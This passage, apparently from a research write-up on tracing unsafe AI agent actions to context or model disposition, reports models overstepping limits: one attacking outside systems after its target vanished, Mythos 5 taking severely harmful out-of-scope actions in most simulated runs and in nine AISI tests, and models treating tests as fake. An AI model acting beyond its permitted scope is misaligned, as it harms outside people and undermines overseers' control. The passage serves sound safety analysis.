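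Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real and assumed that it had permission. The important factor was a limit that the prompt didn't state. Similarly, a third model attacked outside systems after its assigned target had shut down. When researchers added an option to end the task if the environment failed, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding the target gone. Deleting segments can't reveal a missing limit or a missing option to end the task, so an investigator also has to add text. Some of the assumptions that Foulds and Frank review can represent the effect of missing text, because they set a maximum number of instances of a kind that a positive bag may contain. If the maximum for "a clear prohibition" is zero, any run that contains one is negative.

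To separate the model's contribution from the context's, researchers gave the same transcripts to other models. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 always did. The context was identical, so the difference came from the models. However, Opus 5 almost never held back in the third model's transcript, so a model's disposition can depend heavily on the situation. The other models were also continuing actions they had not chosen.

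New simulated runs avoid that problem. Anthropic built tasks whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12% to 39% for seven other Claude models. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because an automated auditor was trying to provoke such behaviour. The models that acted harmfully also treated the situation as fake in some way, correctly this time, since the runs were simulated.

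A separate case makes the misconfiguration an even less likely explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 still took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic found no single root cause in Mythos 5's training. However, a version trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released version scored 4.1. Part of the cause may therefore lie in training choices, which searching a trajectory could not reveal.

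"No external trigger" is the right output if replacing the outside text leaves the unsafe action about as likely, and if the action recurs in new runs with different material. Something in the situation, such as an impossible task or a missing limit, may still have been necessary, and the report should note it.

Runs without an external trigger also cause trouble in training. Under the standard assumption, every unsafe run must contain a positive segment, so a scorer learns to blame some harmless email. One remedy is to add a "leak" to noisy-OR pooling, a probability $\varepsilon$ that the model acts unsafely with no trigger at all:

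$$p = 1 - (1 - \varepsilon)\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - s_i).$$

If every email scores zero, an unsafe run now has a loss of $-\ln \varepsilon$ instead of an infinite one. With $\varepsilon = 0.82$, the rate for Mythos 5 in the simulated runs, that loss is 0.20, so training on the run does little to raise any email's score. With $\varepsilon = 0.12$, the lowest rate among the other models, the loss is 2.12, and training raises the scores much more. The leak $\varepsilon$ therefore has to be estimated for each model and kind of task, from runs known to contain no planted instruction.
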